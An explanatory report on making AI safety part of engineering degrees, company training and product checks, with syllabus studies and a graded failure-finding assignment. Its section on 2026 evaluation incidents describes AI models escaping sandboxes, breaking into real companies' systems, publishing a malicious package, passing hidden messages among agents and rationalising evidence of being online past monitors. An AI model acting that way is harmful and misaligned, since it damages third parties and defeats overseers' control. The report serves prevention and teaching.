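# Integrating AI safety into engineering training and product teams

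## What it means to make safety part of ordinary engineering

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Specialists have done much of it, either by studying how models go wrong or by reviewing products before they ship. Some universities and companies now want ordinary engineers, who write the code, prepare the data and set up the servers, to do part of it. They teach safety in degrees, train staff in it and add safety checks to product schedules. It is uncertain how far these efforts go. Safety can become central to engineers' work, or it can stay compulsory but peripheral, meaning that everyone must do it but it has no effect on grades, promotion, schedules or launch decisions.

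### The terms

Many companies use the wider label "responsible AI" for work on the safety, fairness, privacy and transparency of AI products. Microsoft has six responsible AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Improving speech recognition for regional accents counts as responsible AI but not as AI safety, which includes work such as making sure an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering) cannot wipe a customer's database. When a company reports how many people it has trained in responsible AI, the training may therefore have contained very little safety.

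Mainstreaming, a term from gender policy, means making a concern part of everyone's ordinary work instead of the job of a separate unit. Older industries are the usual model. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Mark Peters of Battelle, a research organisation that handles nuclear and biological hazards, argued that safety is part of the culture in fields with a long history of managing risk. Microsoft provides an example in AI. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company added threat modelling for agents to the development process its engineers already follow, and more than 3,000 of them attended workshops on it. Threat modelling is a structured exercise in which a team lists how someone could attack its system, how the system could fail, and what would prevent either.

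Companies that mainstream safety still have specialists, and they place them in different ways. A central safety team works outside the product teams and sets rules, reviews products, or both. Microsoft's central review covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. An embedded specialist is a safety expert inside a product or research team, such as a biosecurity researcher who works every day with the people training a new model. A champion is a product engineer with extra safety training who advises colleagues part-time. For example, a search team might consult the champion among its engineers before giving a model access to a new tool.

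### Three places, and who is in them

Safety teaching in degree courses reaches students, including the many who will never join a safety team. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the National Academies workshop that she lets her students use language models for homework and penalises false citations and misinformation. Company training reaches working engineers, some of whom graduated before these systems existed, but usually only those on the company's own payroll. Safety checks in product development reach anyone who wants to ship something, whether or not they have taken a course, because the checks are attached to the product. The strongest of these is the launch gate, which a product must pass before it can be released.

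### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had reached the real internet and broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and these ones measure hacking ability. The tester puts a model in a sealed-off computing environment, called a sandbox, with a fictional target and a hidden piece of text to retrieve. Testers switch off the usual safeguards to see the model's full ability, so they rely heavily on the sandbox to contain it.

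In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four such incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. In seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. In one of these runs, the model published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In four others, the model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

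Anthropic first described the incidents publicly in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, Irregular, and said that neither had known about it. It judged the failure to be closer to an operational error than a fault in the models. By September it had partly revised this view. Its researchers had concluded that the models also explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and took harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of their task. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

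OpenAI's case is harder to blame on a wrong setting. In July 2026 its models escaped a sandbox that the company had tested and validated, by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Still, many of the decisions around the escape were routine. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it ran monitors that read its models' written reasoning on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, though this is probably optimistic because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. When the agents began passing messages to one another through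 a shared internal service, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who ran the response in early July did not know about the message channel. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced suspicious network activity to the evaluation on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The company took the compromised service offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents were on the internet again. Many of the workloads had shared a single credential by design. OpenAI adds that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes, or from a change by someone who did not realise that the system was relevant to security. That person will often be an engineer with no safety role.

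So what could an engineer have checked? In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) the company sets out what it now asks of its test partners. Much of it is within reach of anyone who can configure a server:

- Before every evaluation, confirm that the sandbox has no route to the internet.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent that cannot finish a task will often look for a way round it.
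- State in the prompt which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor each run live, with a monitor that has the scope of the exercise and can end it.

A team could add a search to see whether a made-up company name belongs to a real company. The first check would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but done little for OpenAI, whose sandbox had passed its tests. The second and fourth checks look more useful for OpenAI.

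Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that both companies' agents also took unauthorised actions online during a British government evaluation. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the Anthropic incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. That seems right, because a company can train every engineer it employs without reaching the contractor's engineer who leaves a connection open. There may now be legal consequences as well. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies, possibly in December 2026.

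### Five questions

A compulsory course is the easy response, but it can still be peripheral to engineering. Five questions help to tell whether a course, or any other measure, is central.

1. Does it count in grades or performance reviews? If not, a sensible person under pressure does the minimum.
2. Does it have time in the main schedule? In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and asked their owners to use the pause for testing and repairs. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems during that month. It is doubtful that the owners would have found the hours otherwise.
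3. Can failing it stop graduation or launch?
4. Does a named person in the line of command own it? Such a person is the risk owner, who must manage a given risk and answers for the outcome. After the Hugging Face incident OpenAI set about writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
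5. Does it survive a deadline? This one is hard to answer in advance, since almost every safety measure looks solid in a quiet month.

In one hypothetical case, a company requires all its engineers to complete a 40-minute online safety module each year, with a quiz they can retake until they pass. In another, students in a machine-learning course build a customer-service chatbot in teams. Each team must also write and run an evaluation that tests whether the chatbot reveals other customers' data, and fix any leaks they find. A team that fails the evaluation fails the project, and the course is required for graduation.

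| Question | Yearly online module | Graded evaluation in a project |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in grades or reviews? | No. Late finishers get a reminder | Yes, for a quarter of the mark |
| Time in the main schedule? | No. People fit it in between meetings | Yes, two of the ten lab weeks |
| Can stop graduation or launch? | No | Yes |
| Owner in the line of command? | No. A training manager runs it, with no say over products | Yes, the lecturer in charge of the course |
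| Survives a deadline? | No. Anyone with a launch that week gets an extension | Depends on the due date |

The module meets none of the criteria, even if nearly everyone completes it. It may still do some good if an engineer remembers something from it at the right moment. The bottom right-hand cell is less clear. If the evaluation and the chatbot are due on the same day, most teams will finish the chatbot first and write the evaluation the night before. Making the evaluation due two weeks earlier and marking the repairs separately would probably fix that.

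A measure with good answers to all five questions can still fail. The tests that went wrong at Anthropic and OpenAI were central to safety work, since both companies used such tests to decide what safeguards a model needed before release. The problems came from the computing environment in which the tests ran.

### The case for leaving it to specialists

Someone could accept everything above and still want specialists to do nearly all of the work, because some of it is hard. Anthropic's researchers needed weeks to see that their first interpretation had been too favourable to the models. They found this out by re-running transcripts from chosen points with altered evidence and by analysing the models' internal activity, which a day's training doesn't prepare anyone to do. A little knowledge could even mislead an engineer. One set of Anthropic's new automated monitors, tried on the transcripts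 afterwards, missed the malicious-package incident because the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated. An engineer who had only taken a short course could easily make the same mistake.

Engineers who want to ship a product are also badly placed to judge it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Experts can lose some of that independence when they move into product teams. At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who had less authority than others in a mixed team and had to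 compromise on practices they thought important. A central team can at least look across products. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes OpenAI as giving up this advantage, though the company denies having disbanded the team.

Safety work also takes engineers' time. In 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features while they did it, which few companies could do often. Even an hour a month from each of 1,000 engineers uses about as much working time as six full-time specialists, and it isn't clear that the scattered hours do more good.

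These arguments are strong when the task is to judge a model or investigate an accident. They are weaker for the checks that would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because no specialist can be present each time someone configures a sandbox, reuses a credential or decides that an alert can wait. Engineers will have to run those checks. Specialists can write them and review the results, which is just as important. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed training environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

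## Teaching safety in engineering and computer science degrees

Students could practise such checks before they configure servers for an employer, but few degrees require it. Researchers have mostly measured teaching on "AI ethics", a broad heading that covers bias, privacy, law and philosophy, with AI safety as a small part. Their figures therefore probably overstate how much AI safety teaching students receive.

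### What syllabus counts have found

The best-known count of ethics coverage in AI courses is already old. In *More Than “If Time Allows”* (2020), Garrett, Beard and Fiesler drew on an earlier collection of 186 courses in AI, machine learning and data science at 20 leading American computer science departments. Only 12% of the technical courses mentioned an ethical topic, even on a generous count. Garrett and colleagues then examined 20 technical courses that did include ethics. Most left it to the last two classes of the term, which are the first to be dropped when a course runs late, and one listed it as a discussion topic "if time allows". Lecturers may, however, teach things that never appear in a syllabus.

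Garrett and colleagues also sorted the topics of 31 separate AI ethics courses into eight categories. Bias came up in 87% of the courses, automation and robots in 71%, and law and policy in 55%. None of the categories was about testing a system to find out how it fails.

A newer study, *How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026), found AI ethics in 83 of 955 AI-related syllabi from top US universities, just under 9%. Most of those 83 courses gave it one or two sessions. This doesn't show a fall from the earlier 12%, because the two research teams chose their courses differently, but it isn't evidence of growth either.

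Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, reviewed 3,395 syllabi from leading Indian engineering institutions and found AI ethics in 75 (2.2%). The share is small partly because they included every computing course they could find, not only those on AI. Of the 75 courses, about 60% gave the subject one session, 20% gave it two, and 7% were devoted entirely to it. About a dozen (16%) covered AI safety and robustness, which includes reliability and resistance to deliberate attack.

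*Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026) covers 36 American programmes in health AI. Of these, 29 taught ethics, but only 8 taught data provenance, meaning where a dataset came from and what its limits are. None of the seven master's degrees taught data provenance. A high count of programmes that teach ethics can therefore mislead, because a student can evidently finish the ethics part without learning a check that anyone building a diagnostic model would need.

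*Who Teaches AI Ethics*, a 2026 survey of 91 computing instructors across the United States, found that they were strongly inclined to teach the subject but faced persistent barriers. Unwillingness among lecturers therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

### What accreditors and guidelines ask for

ABET, the body that accredits engineering and computing degrees in the United States, requires programs to cover ethics. The criterion that Garrett and colleagues quoted in 2020 required "an understanding of professional, ethical, legal, security and social issues and responsibilities". Universities decided how to teach this, and a few lectures with a quiz could plausibly satisfy the criterion. ABET can be more specific, as when it added process hazards to its criteria for chemical engineering.

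The other main influence is CS2023, the curriculum guidelines that the leading computing and AI societies endorsed in early 2024. The previous edition, from 2013, set aside no hours for AI in the top tier of required material. According to *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a white paper from workshops that the National University of Singapore held with Google, the new edition requires substantial coverage of AI. Mittal and colleagues add that it made AI ethics a core requirement for all graduates. But CS2023 is only guidance, and the syllabus counts suggest departments have been slow to follow it.

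The white paper also reports that standard undergraduate degrees typically don't teach students, even in optional courses, how to evaluate and maintain software with AI components, whose behaviour varies from run to run and may drift as the data change. Such teaching would be more relevant to safety than a lecture on fairness, because it is much closer to the work that went wrong in the test incidents of 2026.

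A department that wants to do better has four main formats to choose from, and it can combine them.

| Format | Main cost | Who teaches it | How it becomes peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate course | A place in the degree, often a technical course's | A specialist | Only interested students choose it, or everyone takes it and forgets it |
| Module inside a technical course | One or two classes, plus preparation | Often a visiting philosopher | Students skip it |
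| Safety tasks graded within technical assignments | Design and marking time | The technical lecturer and teaching assistants | It carries too few marks |
| University-wide AI requirement | Revising courses and degree plans everywhere | Lecturers in every faculty | Courses can qualify with no safety in them |

### A separate course

A separate course offers by far the most time. *Designing an Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Engineering* (Schleiss, Manukjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a German bachelor's degree in AI engineering with a module on "AI Reflection and Ethics" in its fourth semester. The module is worth 5 of the degree's 210 credits, or about 150 hours of a student's work. Another module of the same size covers explainable and secure AI. Yet when the researchers mapped the degree against the skills graduates should have, they found ethics explicitly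 only in the core curriculum, which ends after the fourth semester. They also found less on deploying, monitoring and maintaining AI systems than on building prototypes. Students therefore study ethics before they specialise, and may not return to it when they apply AI to tractors or medical devices.

In a survey reported by Georgia Tech, 72% of graduate-studies leaders at 81 American computing programmes thought that master's degrees should require ethics, but only 46% said that their own institution did. One reason for not requiring it was that an ethics course would displace a technical one. Another was the belief that students had covered the subject well enough as undergraduates, which seems optimistic given the syllabus counts.

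Scaling up is a further problem, because a discussion that goes well with 20 people may not go well in a much larger course. Dexter led the development of a course on the social impacts of computing, with instructions to "avoid preaching". The department tried it in small pilot sections and planned to require it of about 300 students a term from autumn 2026.

A seven-week graduate elective at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo is much closer to AI safety. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes its 2024 run, in which 35 students met weekly for three and a half hours. They began with the basics of machine learning and ended with alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its designers intend. At the midpoint, each team picked a concrete failure, such as a chatbot that invents facts, and sketched how to test for it and reduce it. The final project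 was a fuller plan covering who could be harmed, which tests to use, what would count as success and why the proposed remedies should work.

Attendance counted for 20% of the grade, the midterm presentation for 30% and the final project for 50%, with a pass mark of 60%. A student who came to every class needed half of the remaining marks to pass. The course had no programming labs, so students learned mainly to plan tests rather than run them. Afterwards, several asked for code or live demonstrations. Tan and colleagues mention courses at Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon that include practical work.

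Nineteen of the 35 students answered a survey at the end. Sixteen felt they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety, and two felt they hadn't achieved it at all. Tan and colleagues did not test students before and after the course, and they acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to reply. One team turned its project into a workshop paper at a leading machine-learning conference, which is a good result for seven weeks. But the course was an elective, and electives mostly attract students who already care about the subject.

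Making the course compulsory gets students to attend, but it doesn't connect the course to the rest of the degree. In *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, Alenezi (2026) criticizes degrees for commonly "quarantining" ethics in standalone modules, and argues that students should learn to verify the work of AI systems and be graded on it. The article is conceptual and reports no trial, but its criticism fits the German case.

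### A module inside a technical course

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS is the best-known attempt to teach ethics within computing courses instead of separately. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist, and Alison Simmons, a philosopher, founded it in 2017. Philosophers typically teach one lecture per course, often with a short assignment. The founders had noticed that even students who care about ethics lose sight of it while working on a design problem, so they wanted students to consider ethics repeatedly during technical work until it became a habit.

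The Harvard Crimson's *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* (2023) gives a student reporter's view. About 50 of the nearly 200 students in a programming course came to the ethics lecture, which was held two days after the midterm exam. Students then had to write 400 words on what a software engineer should do if they foresee that a design choice would cause harm. The reporter answered, roughly, that the engineer shouldn't make that choice, but learned no method for foreseeing or preventing the harm.

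A magazine article with a handful of interviews is weak evidence, and some of the students in it enjoyed the lectures. But the complaint about method is serious because it concerns the part that an engineer would use. In another Harvard course, Professor Salil Vadhan addressed this with a homework problem that had students express ideas of fairness mathematically.

Northeastern University in Boston runs a shorter version, which Kopec, Magnani and colleagues describe in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2023). Its modules take at most two classes, each an hour and forty minutes long. In an AI course, for example, students listed everyone self-driving cars would affect and worked out where those people's interests would clash. In a second class, they looked for sources of bias in tools such as facial recognition.

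The modules challenge beliefs that the teachers had often heard in class. Many students thought that technology is only a tool, so any blame falls on the user. Others thought that anything legal is acceptable, or that a compliance board would deal with any moral problem later. Students who expect to leave these problems to a compliance board will probably leave them to the central safety team when they become engineers.

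Harvard's team had advised that such a programme needs funding for postdoctoral fellows and teaching assistants, and the full participation of computing professors. Northeastern ran one with two permanent teachers, who covered seven class sections in a term for the equivalent of one course's teaching load. The computing lecturers had little say in some of the modules, which saves them time, but students may well notice that their own professor has left the subject to a visiting teacher.

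Modules within computer science courses can reach many students. The University of Toronto counted more than 8,000 enrolments in one academic year in courses that contained its ethics modules, far more than any elective on AI safety attracts.

### Safety tasks inside technical assignments

When the lecturer who teaches the technical material also sets the safety task, safety doesn't need a separate place in the timetable. This teaching can start in the first term. *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes* describes assignments in which beginners learn conditionals and loops by working on real ethical dilemmas.

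*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes an exercise closer to safety at the University of Washington Tacoma. Students examined three "skills", which are add-ons that give an AI agent new instructions and settings. All three were useful and had harmless scripts, but the danger was in their instructions and settings. One skill had the agent add text to its own instruction file, which it would follow in later sessions. Another let the agent act without asking the user each time. The third kept the agent running after the user had stopped work. Students had to commit to a recommendation to approve, change or reject each skill before they ran an automated scanner.

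Students tended to inspect the code and needed guidance before they asked what they would be allowing the agent to do. An engineer could make the same mistake when connecting an agent to a company's files. There is only slight evidence that the students learned from the exercise. Eleven of the 22 completed surveys before and after, and on average they reported more confidence on all four questions. Confidence is an awkward measure in security because overconfidence is a familiar problem. However, the exercise takes only two class sessions, and other lecturers can reuse the materials.

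The weakness of this format is in how it is marked. If the safety task is worth 5% of an assignment, a tired student will sensibly skip it. If markers reward fluent writing about possible risks, students can have a chatbot write it. Technical lecturers also have to know enough about safety to set a good task, and some will need a specialist's help the first time.

### University-wide AI requirements

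Purdue University in Indiana requires every undergraduate who enters from autumn 2026 to take an approved AI course. Indiana Public Media's *IU, Purdue add AI requirements to curriculum ahead of new school year* (2026) reports 22 approved courses and 331 revised plans of study. Haley Oliver-Jischke, the senior vice provost in charge, told The Washington Times (2026) that the work had been an "absolute, massive lift". The incoming class has about 10,000 students, so even one good hour on safety would reach more people than most specialist courses ever will.

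Whether students get that hour depends on the course they choose. Purdue University's *Expected Outcomes* lists six key skills, and a course qualifies if its aims match at least four:

- Making decisions in a field with the help of AI.
- Using and comparing current AI tools.
- Identifying what the tools can and can't do.
- Keeping up with new developments.
- Communicating clearly about the use of AI.
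- Recognising ethical principles, trade-offs and consequences.

A course can therefore qualify without covering ethics, and none of the six skills is about building or testing an AI system so that it does no harm. Purdue's science, technology and society requirement, part of the same core curriculum, is stricter because a course must meet all of its outcomes, including one on the ethical implications of technology.

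Purdue University's *Purdue’s AI competency graduation requirement begins in every undergraduate degree program* describes the aim as critical thinking, responsible use and deciding whether AI suits a task at all, rather than simply learning to operate tools. That seems a fair description of the courses in, say, finance or food science. But these are the skills of a careful user, who can do little about a fault that engineers left in a loan-scoring model.

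First-year engineering courses at Purdue University cover recognising how AI systems fail, validating their results and documenting their use, according to the university's *Preparing Purdue Engineers to Use AI Thoughtfully and Responsibly*. In one course, students train models to recognise traffic signs and measure how well the models perform. AI safety depends on these practices, although they belong more to ordinary engineering.

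In *Southampton leads the way with introduction of artificial intelligence skills* (2026), the University of Southampton in England promises that every undergraduate will complete a course on AI skills, ethics and creativity, and then study applications in their own discipline. The announcement doesn't give the hours, credits or form of assessment. According to Durham University's *Southampton plans AI training for all undergraduates*, the course's compulsory status is only implied.

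Both universities mainly teach the use of AI, which is fine as long as nobody counts it as safety training. In January, when Purdue's plan was new, Caroline Levander of Rice University warned that it could become "another box to check", The Washington Times reported. That risk is greater for safety than for tool use, because students already want to get better with the tools.

### Attitudes and conduct

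Evaluations of ethics teaching mostly measure what students say about themselves. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto have published a series of these evaluations, including a 2022 study of two modules in a second programming course. According to the university's *Publications and Presentations*, students' interest in ethics and technology rose significantly, as did their confidence in identifying and discussing ethical issues.

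In *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2023) then studied students who had encountered ethics modules in several courses. More modules were not necessarily better, and a modest number spread over the degree might be enough to maintain students' attitudes and confidence.

Kopec and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. They registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed students before and after the Northeastern modules, asking them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of 416 students, 189 gave usable answers both times. One statement, included as a check, was about how sure students had been, before they enrolled, that they wanted to study computing. The modules couldn't affect this, so the answers should have stayed the same.

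| Statement (shortened) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology design involves values at several points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Whatever the law permits is morally permissible (the modules aim to lower this) | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
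| Check: before enrolling, I was sure that I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

Responses to the check changed as much as responses to the statement about considering each choice, and slightly more than responses to the one about other experts. That leaves two believable changes, on values in design and on the law. More than 60% of students had given the strongest possible answer to each of the other statements before the module began, so those responses could not change much. The study also had no comparison group, so something else in the term could have contributed.

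After the modules, students agreed that they had become better at noticing ethical implications (4.13) and more motivated to address ethical concerns in their careers (4.03). They did not agree that the modules had improved their programming (2.58), so the higher ratings weren't just politeness. But students who sincerely feel more motivated after a course may still release untested models later.

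Two older studies give reason to doubt that attitudes carry over. Erin Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) followed students at American colleges and found that their concern for public welfare fell during their engineering degrees. If the rest of a degree weakens that concern, it will be hard to restore with two classes. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave software engineering students and professional developers a set of workplace dilemmas, and showed some of them the code of ethics of the ACM, the largest computing society. They found no evidence that the code changed people's answers, even though answering a questionnaire is much easier than standing up to a manager.

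The nearest thing to evidence on conduct comes from *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (2024). Horton, Liu and colleagues asked students who had done an industrial or research placement whether the modules had helped them recognise and handle ethical situations at work. The answers suggested that the modules can help, although Horton and colleagues call for further assessment. The evidence is also limited because it relies on students' own accounts, and students can't report problems they failed to notice.

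Defenders of short modules reply that nobody designed them to change conduct on their own. Kopec and colleagues describe theirs as the foundation for a preliminary step, and accept that a short programme can't remove the social and economic obstacles to responsible design. Simmons told the Crimson that she expected repeated modules to have an effect, and that the proof would be the work students do in industry.

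This is a reasonable reply, since no one expects two lectures on structures to teach a student to build a safe bridge, and engineers learn much of their trade on the job. But the defenders must then say what comes after the preliminary step, and more modules may not be the answer. Toronto's 2023 study suggests that attitudes level off after a few modules. Conduct may keep improving after that, but nobody has shown that it does. It seems more likely that students need graded practice, under a deadline, at finding faults in systems they have built themselves.

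*Ethics vs. Abstraction* (2024) reports a laboratory study that randomly assigned 85 students to learn a standard method for grouping data with or without ethics content. It assessed both their technical knowledge and their ability to spot ethical issues. A department could test its safety teaching with the same design and a harder outcome, such as whether students find a dangerous fault some months later.

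### An assignment with 30% for finding failures

Suppose teams in a machine-learning course must build a model that recognises traffic signs from photographs. Of 100 marks, 70 are for the usual criteria of data preparation, model training, accuracy and clean code. The other 30 are for finding and documenting failures. Teams must freeze their model a week before the deadline and spend that week trying to make it fail.

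| Part | Marks | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | 5 | A ranked list, written before testing, of how the model could fail, who would get hurt and how the team will check |
| Failures found | 10 | 2 marks each for up to three different failures that the marker can reproduce with the team's script, and 4 for a flaw that the lecturer has planted |
| Record | 5 | The conditions, frequency and seriousness of each failure, clear enough for another team to repeat the test |
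| Repair | 6 | One failure fixed and tested on new data, with a check that nothing else got worse |
| Release decision | 4 | Approve, require changes or reject, defended in a five-minute conversation |

One team's model gets 96% of 2,000 test photographs right, which leaves 80 errors. Under ordinary marking the team would stop there, but here it also sorts the errors by type of sign and time of day. The test set has 100 stop signs, 20 of them photographed at dusk. The model misreads nine of those 20 (45%) and one of the other 80 (about 1%). The dusk errors barely affect the overall score because stop signs at dusk make up only 1% of the test set.

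The team adds darkened copies of its training photographs and retrains the model. It can't judge the repair on the same 20 photographs, since it chose the repair after looking at them, so it takes 40 new ones. The old model misreads 17 of these and the new one misreads 4. Overall accuracy falls from 96% to 95.4%. A lecturer who gives marks for every fraction of a per cent would penalise the team for making its model safer. It is better to give full accuracy marks to any model above, say, 94%.

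Four errors in 40 is still far too many for a car. The team should reject the model for use at dusk or require changes, and it should get full marks for saying so. Students often assume they must present their project as a success, and the conversation with the marker is a good time to correct that assumption.

The assignment is a seeded hazard test, in which someone plants a known flaw to see whether a team finds it. The lecturer adds 150 photographs of speed-limit signs to the training data, each showing a sign with a small yellow sticker and falsely labelled "end of speed limit". The model learns to classify signs with a yellow sticker this way, so anyone could fool it by putting a sticker on a sign. No sign in the test set has a sticker, so the flaw doesn't affect the accuracy score. A team will find the flaw only by looking through the training data or testing the model on altered signs.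 To measure what students do, the lecturer can record how many teams find it each year and compare students who have taken an ethics module with those who haven't.

Making safety worth 30 per cent of the marks does not by itself stop a technically strong team from neglecting it. A team might earn 68 of the 70 technical marks but only 3 of the 30 safety marks, for a vague page saying that "the model may be biased", and still pass comfortably with 71. The assignment therefore also needs a rule that no team passes with fewer than 12 of the 30 safety marks.

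Teams will also look for shortcuts. A team could build a bad model on purpose so that failures are easy to find, but it would lose marks for accuracy and get credit for at most three failures in its own model. Many teams will use an AI agent to find failures and write the report. The lecturer can allow this, since engineers at work will do the same. The marker runs the script to check whether each failure is real, and asks each team in the conversation why it would or wouldn't release the model.

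Marking 60 teams takes 30 hours, at half an hour per team including the conversation. Planting and checking a new flaw every year might take the lecturer another day, but reusing the old one won't work because last year's students will tell the new ones about it. The department should also write the 12-mark minimum into the official course description, because it may disappear when someone else takes over the teaching if it exists only in one lecturer's assignment sheet.

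## Training working engineers inside companies

Improving degree courses won't help engineers who have already graduated, few of whom seem to have studied safety. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, interviewed 16 people who build AI products and 24 who teach such people about responsible AI, across 16 organisations. With few exceptions, the interviewees had not learned about ethics in a computer science course, either because they had studied something else or because the course left it out.

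### How engineers learn about safety at work

Most interviewees taught themselves about responsible AI. Some employers required a course, but many interviewees described searching their company's internal pages, reading books about biased algorithms and following people on social media. Newcomers can easily miss good material if they don't know which words to search for. One educator's company had called the subject "fairness" before it settled on "responsible AI", and a new employee might not know to try either term.

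Colleagues were the other main source of learning. Interviewees set up reading groups and chat channels, and some became their team's teacher while still learning themselves, because people kept asking them questions. Many taught as a side project, so the teaching could easily stop. Companies reorganised some teaching teams and laid off other educators, and one interviewee came to see teaching as "not my job anymore". Junior engineers also pick up their senior colleagues' beliefs, which may include the idea that safety is someone else's responsibility.

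Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) held workshops with 21 educators from industry for *The Conduit by which Change Happens*. They found that people learn from one another during particular tasks, such as thinking through a product's possible effects as a team or deciding what a company principle means in practice, and that there is a significant gap between this kind of learning and current training. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the interview study, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it appears.

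Formal training tends to focus on metrics and company procedure. In a typical metrics lesson, engineers calculate whether a model is equally accurate for different groups of people. Engineers are comfortable with this work, and it is easy to mark. One educator had learners reproduce a paper on removing gender bias from a model's representations of words. The educator worried that they would think a bit of linear algebra could solve the problem, but thought they probably wouldn't care about the problem at all without the exercise.

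Procedural lessons teach people to use the company's templates and get through its review. One educator compared the aim to that of a daily team meeting, where success means the meeting took place. Another described employees who knew their company had AI principles but could not name one.

Many of the engineers and educators wanted training to cover more about how AI systems hurt people, ideally through real cases from the engineer's own field. Employers wanted short courses that could reach many people. One educator had to produce an exercise anyone could finish within an hour, and another considered a five-minute video. Some engineers added to this pressure because they only wanted to know what the review required so that they could do it.

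Madaio and colleagues criticize this slant, and for fairness they are probably right, because no metric can settle what people owe one another. The slant does less harm in AI safety, where some questions, such as whether a sandbox can reach the internet, have right answers and a procedure is a good way to find them. A procedure is less help to someone deciding whether an odd line in a log justifies stopping a run that took a week to set up.

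All 16 engineers and other practitioners in the interview study had some experience of responsible AI, so the study didn't include people with no interest in it. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed more such people for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. They spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had produced templates, workflows and training modules. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part that helped with the current task. Another team completed its templates afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One developer would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them compulsory, but the other team's templates suggest that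 the organisation would then have received paperwork completed afterwards to show compliance.

### Building a programme

It makes sense to start with the people whose decisions can cause or prevent a serious accident. Suppose a company has 400 engineers, 25 of whom set up environments for testing models. A yearly 40-minute module for all 400 takes about 267 hours of working time, while two hours of practice four times a year for the 25 takes 200. The practice sessions should also include the product managers who set dates and sign agreements, the evaluators who write tests and read the results, and any contractors who do the same work, as an outside partner did for Anthropic.

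A company could also start with volunteers. *Making Transparency Advocates* (2024) proposes educating committed employees to press for openness about algorithms within their organisations. Volunteers will probably learn faster, but an engineer who makes a safety mistake, such as leaving a connection open, may well not be one of them.

The skills to teach should come from past incidents and near misses. For each one, the trainer asks what each person decided, what that person could see at the time, and what would have led to a better decision. Often the problem needs a fix other than training. If an engineer knew about a check but had no time for it, the schedule has to change. If nobody had the authority to stop a run, a course won't give it to anyone. If a script can do the check, someone should write the script. The trainer should describe each remaining skill as something an observer could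 watch an engineer do. For example, "shows from inside the sandbox that no outside address responds" is much better than "understands the importance of isolation".

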